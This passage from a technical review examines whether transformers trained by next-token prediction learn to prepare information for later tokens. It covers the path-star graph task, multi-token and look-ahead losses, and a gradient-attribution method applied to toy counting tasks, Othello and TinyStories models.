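| guessing an arm | | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| ordinary | GPT-Mini | 49.8% | 49.1% | 19.1% | 8.1% | 0% |
| ordinary | GPT-2 Large | 48.9% | 49.2% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| ordinary | Mamba | 48.5% | 48.7% | 20.2% | 9.3% | 0% |
| reversed path | GPT-Mini | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 0% |
| reversed path | GPT-2 Large | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
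| reversed path | Mamba | 98.5% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 0% |
| answer hidden | GPT-Mini | 99.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| answer hidden | GPT-2 Large | 99.9% | 0% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0% |
| answer hidden | Mamba | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With ordinary training, no model does better than guessing. To check that the models had learned the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first node. On all sizes except 20 × 5, the models then followed the arm from that node to its end in at least 95.9% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal.

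In the reversed version, the model writes the path from goal to start, and nearly every model succeeds. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that the architectures can both express and learn the right-to-left solution. This slightly overstates the result, because a reversed model needs only one lookup per token, whereas the original task requires all the lookups before the first choice. An arm of 20 nodes requires 18 sequential lookups, and GPT-Mini has only 12 layers. A cleverer algorithm could work with fewer layers, but the reversed task doesn't train a model to use one.

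The researchers get a better test by replacing the answer tokens in the input with identical placeholders, so the model can't use the shortcut and has to produce every node from the prompt alone. GPT-2 Large then solves three of the five graph sizes in the table, and also 2 × 10 (98.8%). On 5 × 5 graphs, it learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it worked backwards.

That order does not show how the model learned to make the first choice. Gradients from later losses may have taught it, or circuit sharing could have spread the skill from the late placeholders to the earlier ones without those gradients. Blocking gradients between the answer positions would distinguish the two explanations.

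Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first choice, with the rest of the path removed. Its accuracy stayed at chance, with 50.2% on 2 × 5 graphs and 18.9% on 5 × 5. The first choice is therefore hard to learn from its own loss even without the shortcut, and when the shortcut is available, the later losses don't help.

### Does ordinary training have to fail?

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with 11 training runs per setting and then varied the prompt. When the edges of each arm stayed together in order and the query came before the graph, every run succeeded with ordinary training. But this is weak evidence against the original account, because the right first node is then always a fixed distance before the goal in the edge list, so a model can just copy it.

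The later experiments by Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, make a stronger case. With shuffled edges, small transformers failed on graphs of only nine nodes, even though they received new graphs throughout training. Several changes made small graphs learnable:

- masking or replacing some of the answer tokens in the input
- training on certain branching trees and testing on the original graphs
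- mixing arms of different lengths in training
- naming a random node from the correct arm in the query, instead of always naming the goal

The last change is the most informative, because it leaves the shortcut fully available. In the example above, a query for 60 requires one lookup to find 8, and a query for 22 requires two. A model can learn the one-step case and build on it. Frydenlund concludes that the task is hard because the original training data lack these easier cases, and that preventing the shortcut is unnecessary.

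This refutes the claim that next-token prediction cannot learn the task, but it does not show that later losses can teach the task, since the later nodes are as easy to copy as before. The new signal most likely comes from the loss on the first choice, which now falls as the model makes partial progress. Masking, by contrast, makes the losses on later nodes depend on longer stretches of the path.

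The remedies are also fragile. In a setup close to the original, with a fixed set of graphs, 100 labels and the query after the graph, random query nodes worked in only 3 of 20 runs. All the methods stop working as arms become longer or more numerous. In some of Frydenlund's experiments, models failed to reconstruct an arm even after being told which one to follow, which suggests that the difficulty is more in chaining lookups than in choosing between plans.

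It is unknown how far the failure extends beyond graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it also affects story-writing, where an author may have to decide on the resolution before writing the conflict, but they didn't test this. Frydenlund considers the conjecture unfounded or very limited, because a small change to the graphs makes the task learnable.

### Adding losses that the shortcut cannot lower

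Other researchers have changed the training objective. In multi-token prediction, which Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, the hidden state at position $i$ feeds $K$ separate output heads, and head $k$ predicts the token $k$ places ahead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = -\sum_i \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x_{i+k} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i).$$

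The terms with $k=1$ are the ordinary loss. The other terms also apply at position $i$, where the model does not yet have the tokens between $i$ and the target. In the example, the hidden state at 12 has to predict 60 and 22 without access to 8.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) compared this with ordinary training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With a horizon of eight tokens, accuracy averaged over three runs rose from 33.1% to 57.3%. On ordinary text, the extra losses with a horizon of two worsened the perplexity of models with 1.3 billion parameters from 10.52 to 11.00, where perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

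The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a variant of the added loss in which each extra prediction also receives the true tokens between the current position and the predicted one, and suggests that this may help the model "pre-plan its representations". On the path-finding task, revealing those tokens could let the model use the shortcut again.

Future-summary prediction replaces the separate tokens with a summary $s_i$ of a longer stretch of text ahead. A head $g$ predicts the summary from the hidden state at position $i$, and the added loss has the general form

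$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{summary}} = \sum_i D\big(g(h_i),\, s_i\big),$$

where $D$ measures the mismatch. As *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) explains, the summary can be a bag of words, which records the coming tokens without their order, or a set of features from a model that reads the sequence in reverse. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, pretrained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and report gains over both next-token and multi-token prediction in mathematics, reasoning and coding. The idea also works on path-finding. Frydenlund cites earlier work in which a bag-of-words loss solved the task in most cases, and found that a loss which also ranks the coming nodes by order did better.

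Latent look-ahead training gives the model extra computation before it commits to a token. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, select some positions $S$ and, at each of them, feed the final hidden state back in as the next input, $\tau$ times in a row. This produces $\tau$ latent vectors $z_{i,1}, \dots, z_{i,\tau}$, and the added loss trains each one to predict a different coming token:

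$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = -\sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j=1}^{\tau} \log p(x_{i+j} \mid x_{\le i},\, z_{i,1}, \dots, z_{i,\tau}).$$

The loss applies to the inserted latent positions, and its gradient flows back through them to position $i$. The latent vectors can attend to one another in both directions, so a later one can change the first, which the model then uses to predict its next token.

On 9 × 9 Sudoku, a two-layer transformer solved 12.5% of puzzles with ordinary training and 35.5% with latent look-ahead. With the same number of blank tokens and no future targets, it still solved 12.5%. But the network processes blank tokens in parallel, so this comparison removes the repeated passes as well as the future targets. In another Sudoku test, Noci and colleagues kept the repeated passes but trained only the last latent vector. This gave part of the gain, so both the extra computation and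 the future targets contribute. When they added the method to models already pretrained on text, the results were mixed and overall no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Teoh and colleagues' own method returns to the path-finding task with the original 200,000 graphs and 100 labels. It trains a small network $f$ to predict the model's next hidden state from the current one and the next token. In its simplest form, the added loss is

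$$\sum_i \big\| f(h_i, x_{i+1}) - \mathrm{sg}(h_{i+1}) \big\| ,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ detaches the target and the actual distance is a smoothed absolute difference. With this loss, Teoh and colleagues report close to 100% accuracy on graphs of 2 × 10, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, whereas multi-token prediction did not solve all three. A likely reason is that $f$ receives the next node but has no access to the edge list. It cannot look up where that node leads, so the current hidden state has to contain the information already.

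The path-finding task suggests that cross-position gradients teach a model to prepare only when later predictions would be difficult without that preparation. In the sum-of-sines task, a later position needed ten sines at once, and its loss stayed high unless earlier positions had stored them. A later position on a path needs only one edge, which it can find by itself. Even when later positions need the preparation, training may fail to produce it, as happened with GPT-Mini and Mamba on most graphs with hidden answers. The need must also arise during training, and under teacher forcing a wrong first choice never makes a later prediction harder.

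## Three gradient sources, traced in toy tasks and Othello

The path-finding experiments with hidden answers did not settle whether later losses taught GPT-2 Large to make the first choice or whether the skill spread through the shared weights. Rofin and colleagues developed a way to separate such causes for one feature at a time. Their method splits each weight update into three parts, according to how the gradient relates to a chosen hidden state, and adds up how much each part contributed to the feature in that state over the whole training run.

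### Splitting the gradient at one hidden state

Choose a position $i$ and a layer $k$, and call the hidden state there $h$. Any path from a loss back to the weights either passes through $h$ or avoids it. To separate the two kinds of path, detach $h$. Write $\ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$ for the loss at position $j$ computed this way, with "sg" for stop-gradient. It has the same value as $\ell_j$, but its gradient lacks everything that would have passed through $h$. The three components are

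$$g_{\text{direct}} = \nabla_\theta \ell_i - \nabla_\theta \ell_i^{\mathrm{sg}},$$

$$g_{\text{pre-cached}} = \sum_{j > i} \big(\nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big),$$

$$g_{\text{shared}} = \sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}} .$$

The direct component comes from the prediction at position $i$. The pre-cached component comes from later predictions, which depend on $h$ through attention. The shared component is the rest of the gradient, which doesn't pass through $h$. It can still change $h$ because the layers that produce $h$ use the same weights at every position.

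The three add up to the ordinary gradient. Losses before position $i$ do not depend on $h$, so for them $\nabla_\theta \ell_j = \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}}$, and including them in the difference changes nothing. Adding the shared component then cancels every stop-gradient term:

$$g_{\text{direct}} + g_{\text{pre-cached}} + g_{\text{shared}} = \sum_j \big(\nabla_\theta \ell_j - \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}}\big) + \sum_j \nabla_\theta \ell_j^{\mathrm{sg}} = \sum_j \nabla_\theta \ell_j .$$

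This split differs from the split into diagonal and off-diagonal entries of the triangle. Suppose $h$ is at position 5, and a lower layer at position 5 attends to position 2. The gradient of the loss at position 5 then flows through $h$ to the weights used at position 2. This is a cross-position gradient, but it counts as direct because it comes from the immediate prediction at position 5.

A more important mismatch is that the shared component can include gradients from later losses that shape earlier computation. For example, the gradient that teaches position 3 to prepare for position 12 can bypass the hidden state at position 5, so it counts as "shared" relative to position 5. A large shared component therefore does not establish that the model learned the feature at positions where it was immediately useful, because some of it may come from pre-caching at other positions.

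### Features that are useful somewhere else

The choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs leaves out circuit sharing, one of three mechanisms that Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn distinguished in an earlier paper, *On the Emergence of "Useless" Features in Next Token Predictors*.

Circuit sharing can occur in a model that tracks whether a quotation is open. This helps a great deal after a full stop, where a closing quotation mark may come next, but hardly helps after "the", where a noun or adjective follows either way. Because the model uses the same weights at both positions, if it learns to detect an open quotation at full stops, it will probably detect one at "the" as well.

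At "the", this feature isn't a breadcrumb, because it doesn't help the prediction there. It isn't pre-caching either if it could form without a gradient from a later loss reaching "the". With only these two explanations to choose from, a researcher who found the feature with a probe and saw that it was useless at "the" could wrongly conclude that the model pre-caches. A researcher who compared losses could make the opposite mistake. A myopic model also shares its weights across positions and so keeps the feature, which would make the myopia gap small and seem to support breadcrumbs.

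Circuit sharing has one requirement that pre-caching lacks: the feature must help the immediate prediction at some position.

### Removing one source or the other

Rofin and colleagues first tested these ideas by ablation, training a model with one of the sources removed. They removed pre-caching with myopic training, and circuit sharing by giving the model separate weights before and after a chosen position $m$. Separating the weights leaves the gradients through attention in place.

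Combining the two choices gives four kinds of training:

| | later losses reach earlier hidden states | later losses do not |
|---|---|---|
| one set of weights | ordinary | myopic |
| separate weights before and after $m$ | untied | myopic and untied |

In the last case, nothing after position $m$ can affect the earlier weights. Rofin and colleagues compare this model to a split-brain patient, whose two hemispheres cannot communicate.

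Neither ablation exactly matches a component of the gradient. Untying the weights at $m$ stops the two halves of the sequence from sharing weights, but positions within each half still share them. Myopic training removes later losses from all positions at once, whereas the pre-cached component concerns only one position, a difference that matters in Othello.

### Following a feature through training

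The other test, attribution, leaves training as it is and keeps accounts. It has four steps:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. Fit linear probes to its hidden states. Each probe defines a direction $w$, and the projection $\langle w, h\rangle$ is the model's value for the feature.
3. Train the model again from the same starting weights, with the same random seed and the same order of data, so that it goes through the same sequence of weights.
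4. At every update, measure how far each gradient component moves the feature towards the value it had in the finished model.

The second run is necessary because the probe directions do not exist until the first run ends. Storing all the gradient components during the first run would also work, but would take an enormous amount of disk space.

For the measurement, let $\theta^*$ be the final weights. The feature mismatch for an input is

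$$R(\theta) = \tfrac12\big(\langle w, h_\theta\rangle - \langle w, h_{\theta^*}\rangle\big)^2 .$$

It starts at some positive number and is zero at the end of training. The influence of a gradient component $g$ is the inner product

$$I(g) = \langle \nabla_\theta R,\, g\rangle .$$

A step of gradient descent subtracts $\eta g$ from the weights, which lowers $R$ by about $\eta I(g)$ if the step is small. A component with positive influence therefore moved the feature towards its final value, and one with negative influence moved it away. The three components add up to the full gradient, so their influences, summed over training and multiplied by $\eta$, add up to roughly the mismatch at the start.

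The scalar model from the beginning illustrates the accounts. Its hidden state is the result at position 1, so $h = \theta$, $\hat y_1 = h$ and $\hat y_2 = \theta + h$, with targets 1 and 3. Ordinary training moves the shared weight from 1 to 1.4. At weight $\theta$, the direct component is $\theta - 1$, and the pre-cached and shared components are both $2\theta - 3$. The mismatch is $\tfrac12(\theta - 1.4)^2$, which starts at 0.08. The last column gives each component's total contribution over training in very small steps.

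| component | gradient at the start | influence at the start | total reduction of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 0 | 0 | −0.016 |
| pre-cached | −1 | 0.4 | 0.048 |
| shared | −1 | 0.4 | 0.048 |
| sum | −2 | 0.8 | 0.080 |

The direct contribution is negative because the loss at position 1 pushes the weight back down once it exceeds 1, and the other two components have to outweigh this effect. So a component can have a negative total even in a run where the feature emerges easily.

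With $\eta = 0.1$, the step size previously used for this model, the approximation is poor. The summed contributions come to 0.107, a third more than the actual mismatch of 0.08. The method depends on each step being small enough to be nearly linear.

### Splitting a step of Adam

Rofin and colleagues trained their models with Adam, a common optimizer that does not simply subtract a multiple of the gradient. It keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares, and moves each weight by

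$$-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}\,\hat m ,$$

where the hats mark a correction for the first few steps and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The average $m$ splits neatly into three parts, because an average of sums is a sum of averages. The average $v$ does not, because the square of a sum contains cross terms.

Running Adam separately on each gradient component would produce updates that don't add up to the actual update. Suppose one component has a gradient of 3 for some weight and another has $-1$, for a total of 2. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient, so the weight moves by about $-\eta$. Two separate copies of Adam would give updates of about $-\eta$ and $+\eta$, which cancel.

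The fix is to keep a separate $m$ for each component but divide them all by the same $\sqrt{\hat v}$, computed from the full gradient. In the example, the components then contribute $-1.5\eta$ and $+0.5\eta$, which add up to the actual step. The split is exact at every step, but each component's share depends on the others through the common divisor.

The published formulas have a small sign inconsistency. They use the Adam step where the earlier definition uses a gradient, and since the step points the opposite way, a helpful component would get a negative influence. The reported numbers evidently use the more natural sign, so positive values mean movement towards the final feature.

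### Counting tokens before the count is needed

The toy tasks are designed so that a feature is useless at first and necessary later. Each sequence has an input phase of ten tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of three, and an output phase of another ten. Take this input:

`C A B C C A B A C C`

In Majority, the output consists of the most frequent token in the input, here C. In Conditioned Majority, it consists of the token that most often comes right after an A, here B. If several tokens tie, the task draws each output token at random from them.

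During the input phase the next token is random, so the best prediction is a probability of one third for each of the three tokens. Tracking the most frequent token so far doesn't improve the model's predictions until position 10, where it has to predict the first output token. Rofin and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on both tasks with $m = 10$, using ten random seeds and all four kinds of training. The table shows accuracy on the first output token.

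| task | ordinary | untied | myopic | myopic and untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |

The majority task doesn't need any preparation. At position 10, one attention head that weights all positions equally computes the average of the ten token vectors, which is enough to identify the most frequent token. Earlier positions only have to make their own tokens available. Even the model with both ablations nearly solves the task.

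Linear probes after the first layer could nevertheless decode the running majority during the input phase, where it is useless. Decoding was least reliable in the models that were both myopic and untied, and restoring either gradient source improved it. In the attribution test, the shared component dominated during the input phase, and the direct component took over at position 10, where the feature becomes useful. This pattern is expected from circuit sharing, since the weights learn to count from position 10 onward and also count at earlier positions.

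A probe score above zero is expected even in the fully ablated models. At position 1, the most frequent token so far is the current token, which is part of the input. At later positions, an untrained head spreads its attention evenly, which gives something close to a count. The differences in score between the four kinds of training are therefore better evidence than any single score.

### A circuit that needs two layers

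Conditioned Majority requires more coordination between positions. In the intended solution, each position attends to the preceding token in the first layer and records whether it was an A. In the second layer, position 10 attends to the positions that follow an A and counts their tokens. This mechanism resembles an induction head, a circuit transformers use to continue repeated patterns.

The relevant feature is "the preceding token is A". At positions 1 to 9, it doesn't help predict the next token, which is random. But the prediction at position 10 requires this feature from all nine earlier positions, so the gradient of the loss at position 10 trains them to compute it, provided the gradient can reach them.

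Myopic models cannot receive this reward and score only 0.76, with or without shared weights. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the two-layer circuit cannot develop without pre-caching. The myopic score is still far better than guessing, because a myopic model can count tokens, as in Majority, and a token that appears often tends to follow A often. Ties also raise the score because they leave more than one right answer.

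The circuit did not develop, but it is less certain that it *cannot*. At position 10 the feature has a small immediate use, because the model has to know whether the tenth token came after an A. Since the weights are shared across positions, the model could in principle learn the feature there and then compute it at positions 1 to 9 as well. Similarly, the sum-of-sines task has a myopic solution that myopic training never found. The incentive to learn the feature is weak, since it concerns one token out of ten. The version of myopic training used here also handicaps the models' key and value weights. The myopic models still learned to count tokens, but counting involves attending to all positions, which is easier than attending to exactly the right ones.

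The untied models scored 1.00, compared with 0.99 for ordinary training, and their features were easier to recover with probes. In the untied models, the attribution test showed that the pre-cached component built the feature during the input phase. It showed no clear pattern in the ordinary models. Rofin and colleagues suspect that the shared weights let gradients from the output phase push the ordinary models towards a less robust solution, possibly a shortcut.

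The difference in accuracy is too small to mean much, but the explanation is reasonable. Once the output phase has begun, a model can often predict the next token by copying the last one, and the weights that learn to do this must also record preceding tokens during the input phase. Sharing weights across positions can therefore spread a feature to positions where it is useless, and can also interfere with a feature that later positions need.

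### Othello squares that cannot change the next move

Random tokens make it clear which features are useless, but they also make the tasks artificial. The board game Othello is richer, and usefulness can still be defined exactly. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour.

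Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on Othello games in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The model received only the list of squares played, one token per move. It learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers found the board position represented in its hidden states. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that linear probes can recover the board if discs are labeled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

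The moves in the training games are chosen at random from the legal ones. The best possible prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability and depends only on which moves are legal. Rofin and colleagues call a disc useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise.

Consider one row on its own, with X to move:

```
a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
.  O  X  O  O  X  X  O
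```

X can play at a because that traps the O at b against the X at c. If b were an X, the move would be illegal, so b is useful for predicting the next move. If c were an O, the move would still be legal, because the line would run on to the X at f, so c is useless for that prediction. The colour of c still matters for the game, because playing at a flips only b if c is an X, but flips b, c, d and e if c is an O. Those discs also lie on columns and diagonals that later moves will use.

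The example also shows that a disc the definition counts as useless can still help with the next prediction. Changing c, f or g alone makes no difference, but if all three were O, the move at a would be illegal, so a model has to know that at least one of them is an X.

Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 256-dimensional hidden states on 5.12 million Othello games, then fitted linear probes for each square, layer and position. The probes recovered useful discs better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap increased with depth.

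Given the gradient paths, one would expect a growing gap. No later position reads the top layer's output, so the pre-cached component there is exactly zero, while later positions have more computation left in which to use a lower layer's output. But the gap could have other causes. Useful discs tend to lie near empty squares, while useless ones are often deep inside a cluster and may have changed colour more times, so the useless ones could simply be harder to track.

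### Which gradients built the board

Attribution addresses the cause more directly. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each component, summed over training.

| component | useful discs | useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| all three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

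For useless discs, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared influences are positive. Rofin and colleagues conclude that the model represents these discs at all because of the pre-cached and shared influences, and represents them less well because the direct influence is missing.

At the midpoints of the intervals, the total is 15.6 for useful discs and 7.2 for useless ones. The direct component accounts for the whole difference, at 7.6 for useful discs and −1.0 for useless ones. The shared component is much larger than the pre-cached one, at 6.4 compared with 1.8 for useless discs. For useful discs, the pre-cached component is indistinguishable from zero.

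Pre-caching seems to contribute more to the board representation than the small amount these numbers imply. A myopic Othello model, which learns without pre-caching, was much less stable during training, never reached the ordinary model's accuracy, and gave far lower probe scores for the board.

The breadth of the shared component probably explains much of this conflict. For any one hidden state, only gradients from later losses that pass through that state count as pre-cached. A game has 60 positions, and the gradients that teach the other 59 to prepare for later moves mostly count as shared. Myopic training removes all of them. The attribution results are therefore compatible both with a board representation that depends heavily on later losses and with one learned mostly from immediate predictions at other positions. Deciding between these would require splitting the shared component into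 gradients from the immediate prediction at each of the other positions and gradients from the predictions after it. The instability of myopic training and the handicap on its key and value weights may also account for some of the conflict.

The direct result for useless discs is surprising, because one would expect what the model learns from games where a disc matters to carry over to games where it doesn't, making the direct influence positive in both cases. The same square can be useful in one game and useless in another at the same point, and Rofin and colleagues use one probe for both. They separate the cases only when computing the mismatch, while the gradients come from the whole batch of games. Either the carry-over is small, or immediate predictions also push the model to drop useless discs and the two effects cancel. The interval, −4.69 to 2.74, is also wide enough to include a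 moderate effect in either direction.

### How much rests on one run

The Othello results come from a single random seed. The intervals can reflect variation between squares, positions and games, but not between training runs, and the components' relative contributions might differ in another run. Because computing influences is computationally intensive, Rofin and colleagues covered only the 16 central squares, at every fourth position from 4 to 56. Four of these squares hold discs from the start of the game, and none is on an edge, where a disc can be trapped only along that edge.

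The influences varied widely from position to position. The direct component generally seemed to lose importance relative to the pre-cached one as games went on. This is surprising because late in a game there are few predictions left to prepare for, with only a handful of moves remaining after position 56. Rofin and colleagues consider the pattern too noisy for a firm conclusion.

Influence is also limited because it measures movement along the probe direction of the finished model. If the model first represented a disc along one direction and later moved it to another, the gradients that built the first representation could get no credit, or even a negative score. The target is the final model's value for the feature, not the disc's true colour, so where the final model is wrong about a disc, a component gets credit for moving the model towards the mistake. This will happen more often for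 useless discs, which the model represents less well.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Behavioural tests of other Othello models fit this account. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that predict legal moves almost perfectly also generalise based on the board. They randomly labelled each board in a small set 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 examples and looked at its answers for other move sequences. They repeated this with 100 random labellings. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same board, and its answers for different boards should be unrelated.

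The score for telling different boards apart is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for an uninformative one. Vafa and colleagues computed it separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves.

| model | different boards, same legal moves | different boards, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
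| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

All five models confused boards more often when the boards had the same legal moves. In a related test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to output the whole board. When its board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the right one.

Pretraining on Othello made the transformer worse at telling boards apart. Its overall score was 0.624, whereas the same architecture fine-tuned from random weights scored 0.843. This makes sense if training makes boards that call for the same prediction more similar inside the model. Merely failing to learn about discs that don't help predict the next move would not easily explain why pretraining lowered the score.

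The pretrained model did, however, keep some information about the rest of the board. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned models to judge which colour has more discs, which depends equally on every disc, whether or not it affects the next move. The pretrained transformer got 95.6% right, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this doesn't prove that the colour of every disc was already in the hidden states, but pretraining had clearly taught the model something about discs in general.

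Rofin and colleagues use their attribution results to explain these confusions. They argue that the direct component favours discs that affect the next move, and that a model fine-tuned on a few examples relies on what it represents best. This is plausible, but it connects results from different models. Vafa and colleagues tested the first ten moves of games, using models trained on a larger set, while the attribution covers nearly the whole game in one smaller transformer. Running the fine-tuning test on Rofin and colleagues' ordinary and myopic models would test the explanation more directly. If later losses help preserve discs that do not matter yet, the myopic model should confuse boards with the same legal moves more often than the ordinary model does, by more than its lower accuracy on legal moves would explain.

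## Gradient sources in a story model and Gemma 2

The rules of Othello determine which discs affect the next prediction. English has no such rules, so Rofin and colleagues chose features that existing tools can label and measured which gradients had produced them. They did this in a tiny language model that they could retrain repeatedly. For Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, they had only the finished weights, so they needed a substitute for this measurement.

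### Children's stories without later losses

TinyStories is a collection of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in language simple enough for very small models to learn. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with hidden states of 128 numbers on 256,000 excerpts from these stories. Each excerpt was 64 tokens long and started at a random point in a story. They used both ordinary and myopic training, with ten random seeds.

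The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 ± 0.10 and the myopic ones 3.29 ± 0.02. The ordinary models gave the true next token a geometric mean probability of 8.0%, compared with 3.7% for the myopic models. The 0.76 gap in loss opened very early in training and never closed.

To find out what the myopic models lacked, the researchers labelled every token with its part of speech and its grammatical role in the sentence, such as subject or object, and used the ten most common labels of each kind. They also recorded each token's position in the whole story, from 0 for the first token to 1 for the last. Because the excerpts start at random points, a model can't determine this from its position numbers and has to infer it from the content.

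Linear probes recovered nearly all of these features about equally well from both kinds of model. The attribution test, which splits each update into direct, pre-cached and shared parts, gave a similar result for grammar. The table shows whether the direct or the pre-cached influence was larger in the ordinary models at positions 30 to 39.

| layer | grammar labels | place in the story |
|---|---|---|
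| 1 | direct | direct |
| 2 | direct | pre-cached |
| 3 | direct | pre-cached |
| 4 | direct | direct, barely (p = 0.049) |

The bottom row is less informative than the other three, which compare the two influences. The pre-cached influence is always zero in the top layer, so the bottom row tests only whether the direct influence is positive.

For the place in the story, the p-values are about one in seven million in layer 2 and one in 90,000 in layer 3. These overstate the evidence. The test statistics are consistent with a sample of 100 pairs, one for each of ten positions in each of ten runs, but positions in the same run share all their weights, so the pairs are not independent. Ten independent runs could still establish the result, but the p-values would be larger.

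The pre-cached influence on this feature also appeared at a particular stage of training instead of growing steadily. Rofin and colleagues take this as a hint that a circuit involving the feature formed then.

Information about the place in the story probably helps a model's predictions slightly at almost every token. Position 35 has one immediate loss and nearly thirty later ones, so the later losses together can contribute more of the feature's gradient even if it helps each prediction equally. The feature would then be useful for the present prediction, as a breadcrumb is, even though most of its gradient came from later losses. A large pre-cached influence only shows where the training signal came from, and the feature may still have been useful at the position that computed it.

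Rofin and colleagues conclude only that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching. Their grammar result uses part-of-speech labels, which a probe can often identify from the token alone because most common words nearly always have the same part of speech. These labels do not cover harder cases, such as matching a verb to a subject many words back.

Most of what the myopic models lack remains unexplained. Knowing the place in the story is unlikely to account for all of the 0.76. The ability to copy earlier text is a better candidate, since children's stories repeat names and phrases, and a model can predict a repeated phrase by finding where it appeared before. Transformers usually do this with an induction head, and myopic models failed to learn a similar circuit in Conditioned Majority. Rofin and colleagues did not check for copying in the story models.

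They also claim that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but they compared losses, not generated stories. A higher loss means the stories would probably be worse, but not necessarily incoherent.

### Why 0.76 here and 0.12 for GPT-2?

Wu and colleagues found a gap of only 0.12 when they trained GPT-2 on web text. Both experiments trained models from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens, so sequence length can't explain the difference, but the experiments differed in many other ways.

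| | GPT-2 | story model |
|---|---|---|
| text | web passages and search queries | children's stories |
| layers | 12 | 4 |
| parameters | 124 million | about 0.8 million, plus embeddings |
| updates | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| tokens processed | 294 million | 66 million |
| passes through the data | 1 | 4 |
| gradient stops, as described | before the keys and values | after the keys and values |

This result seems to go against the trend in the Pythia experiments, where the gap grew with model size. The model here has less than a hundredth of GPT-2's parameters, but its gap is six times as large. Either the Pythia trend doesn't extend to models this small, or other differences outweigh it.

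Depth could be one reason. A later position in a 12-layer model can do some of the work that earlier positions did not do for it, but a four-layer model has fewer layers in which to do this. The short training could also matter, since slow convergence under myopic training would inflate the gap. Copying may also help prediction more in the stories than in web passages.

Myopic training preserved about 94% of GPT-2's gain from context. The story models have no comparison model without access to earlier positions, so their total gain from context is unknown, and 0.76 could be a large or a moderate share of it.

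The last row of the table could matter more than any of these. In the version that Rofin and colleagues describe, the key and value weights learn only from each position's attention to itself. To see how much this removes, take one attention head and write its output at position $i$ as

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j ,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on position $j$. Let $\delta_i$ be the gradient of the loss at position $i$ with respect to $a_i$. Through this head, the value weights then receive

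$$\text{stop before:}\;\; \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \delta_i h_j^\top, \qquad\qquad \text{stop after:}\;\; \alpha_{ii}\, \delta_i h_i^\top .$$

The key weights lose terms in the same way. If the gradient stops before the keys and values, the key weights receive

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, \big[\delta_i^\top (v_j - a_i)\big]\, q_i h_j^\top ,$$

and if it stops after them, only the term with $j = i$ is left.

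With the later stop, if a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 positions, its value weights receive one of the 50 gradient terms. A head that attends only to the preceding token has $\alpha_{ii} = 0$, so its key and value weights receive no gradient. The query weights get their full gradient in both versions. The model can therefore learn to search among the keys of earlier positions, but no loss trains those keys to be easy to find or the values to be worth retrieving.

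The gradient's smaller size would not be a serious problem by itself, because Adam rescales small gradients. Its direction is a greater problem, because the remaining gradient trains the value weights to extract what a position needs from its own hidden state, which may be quite different from what later positions need from it.

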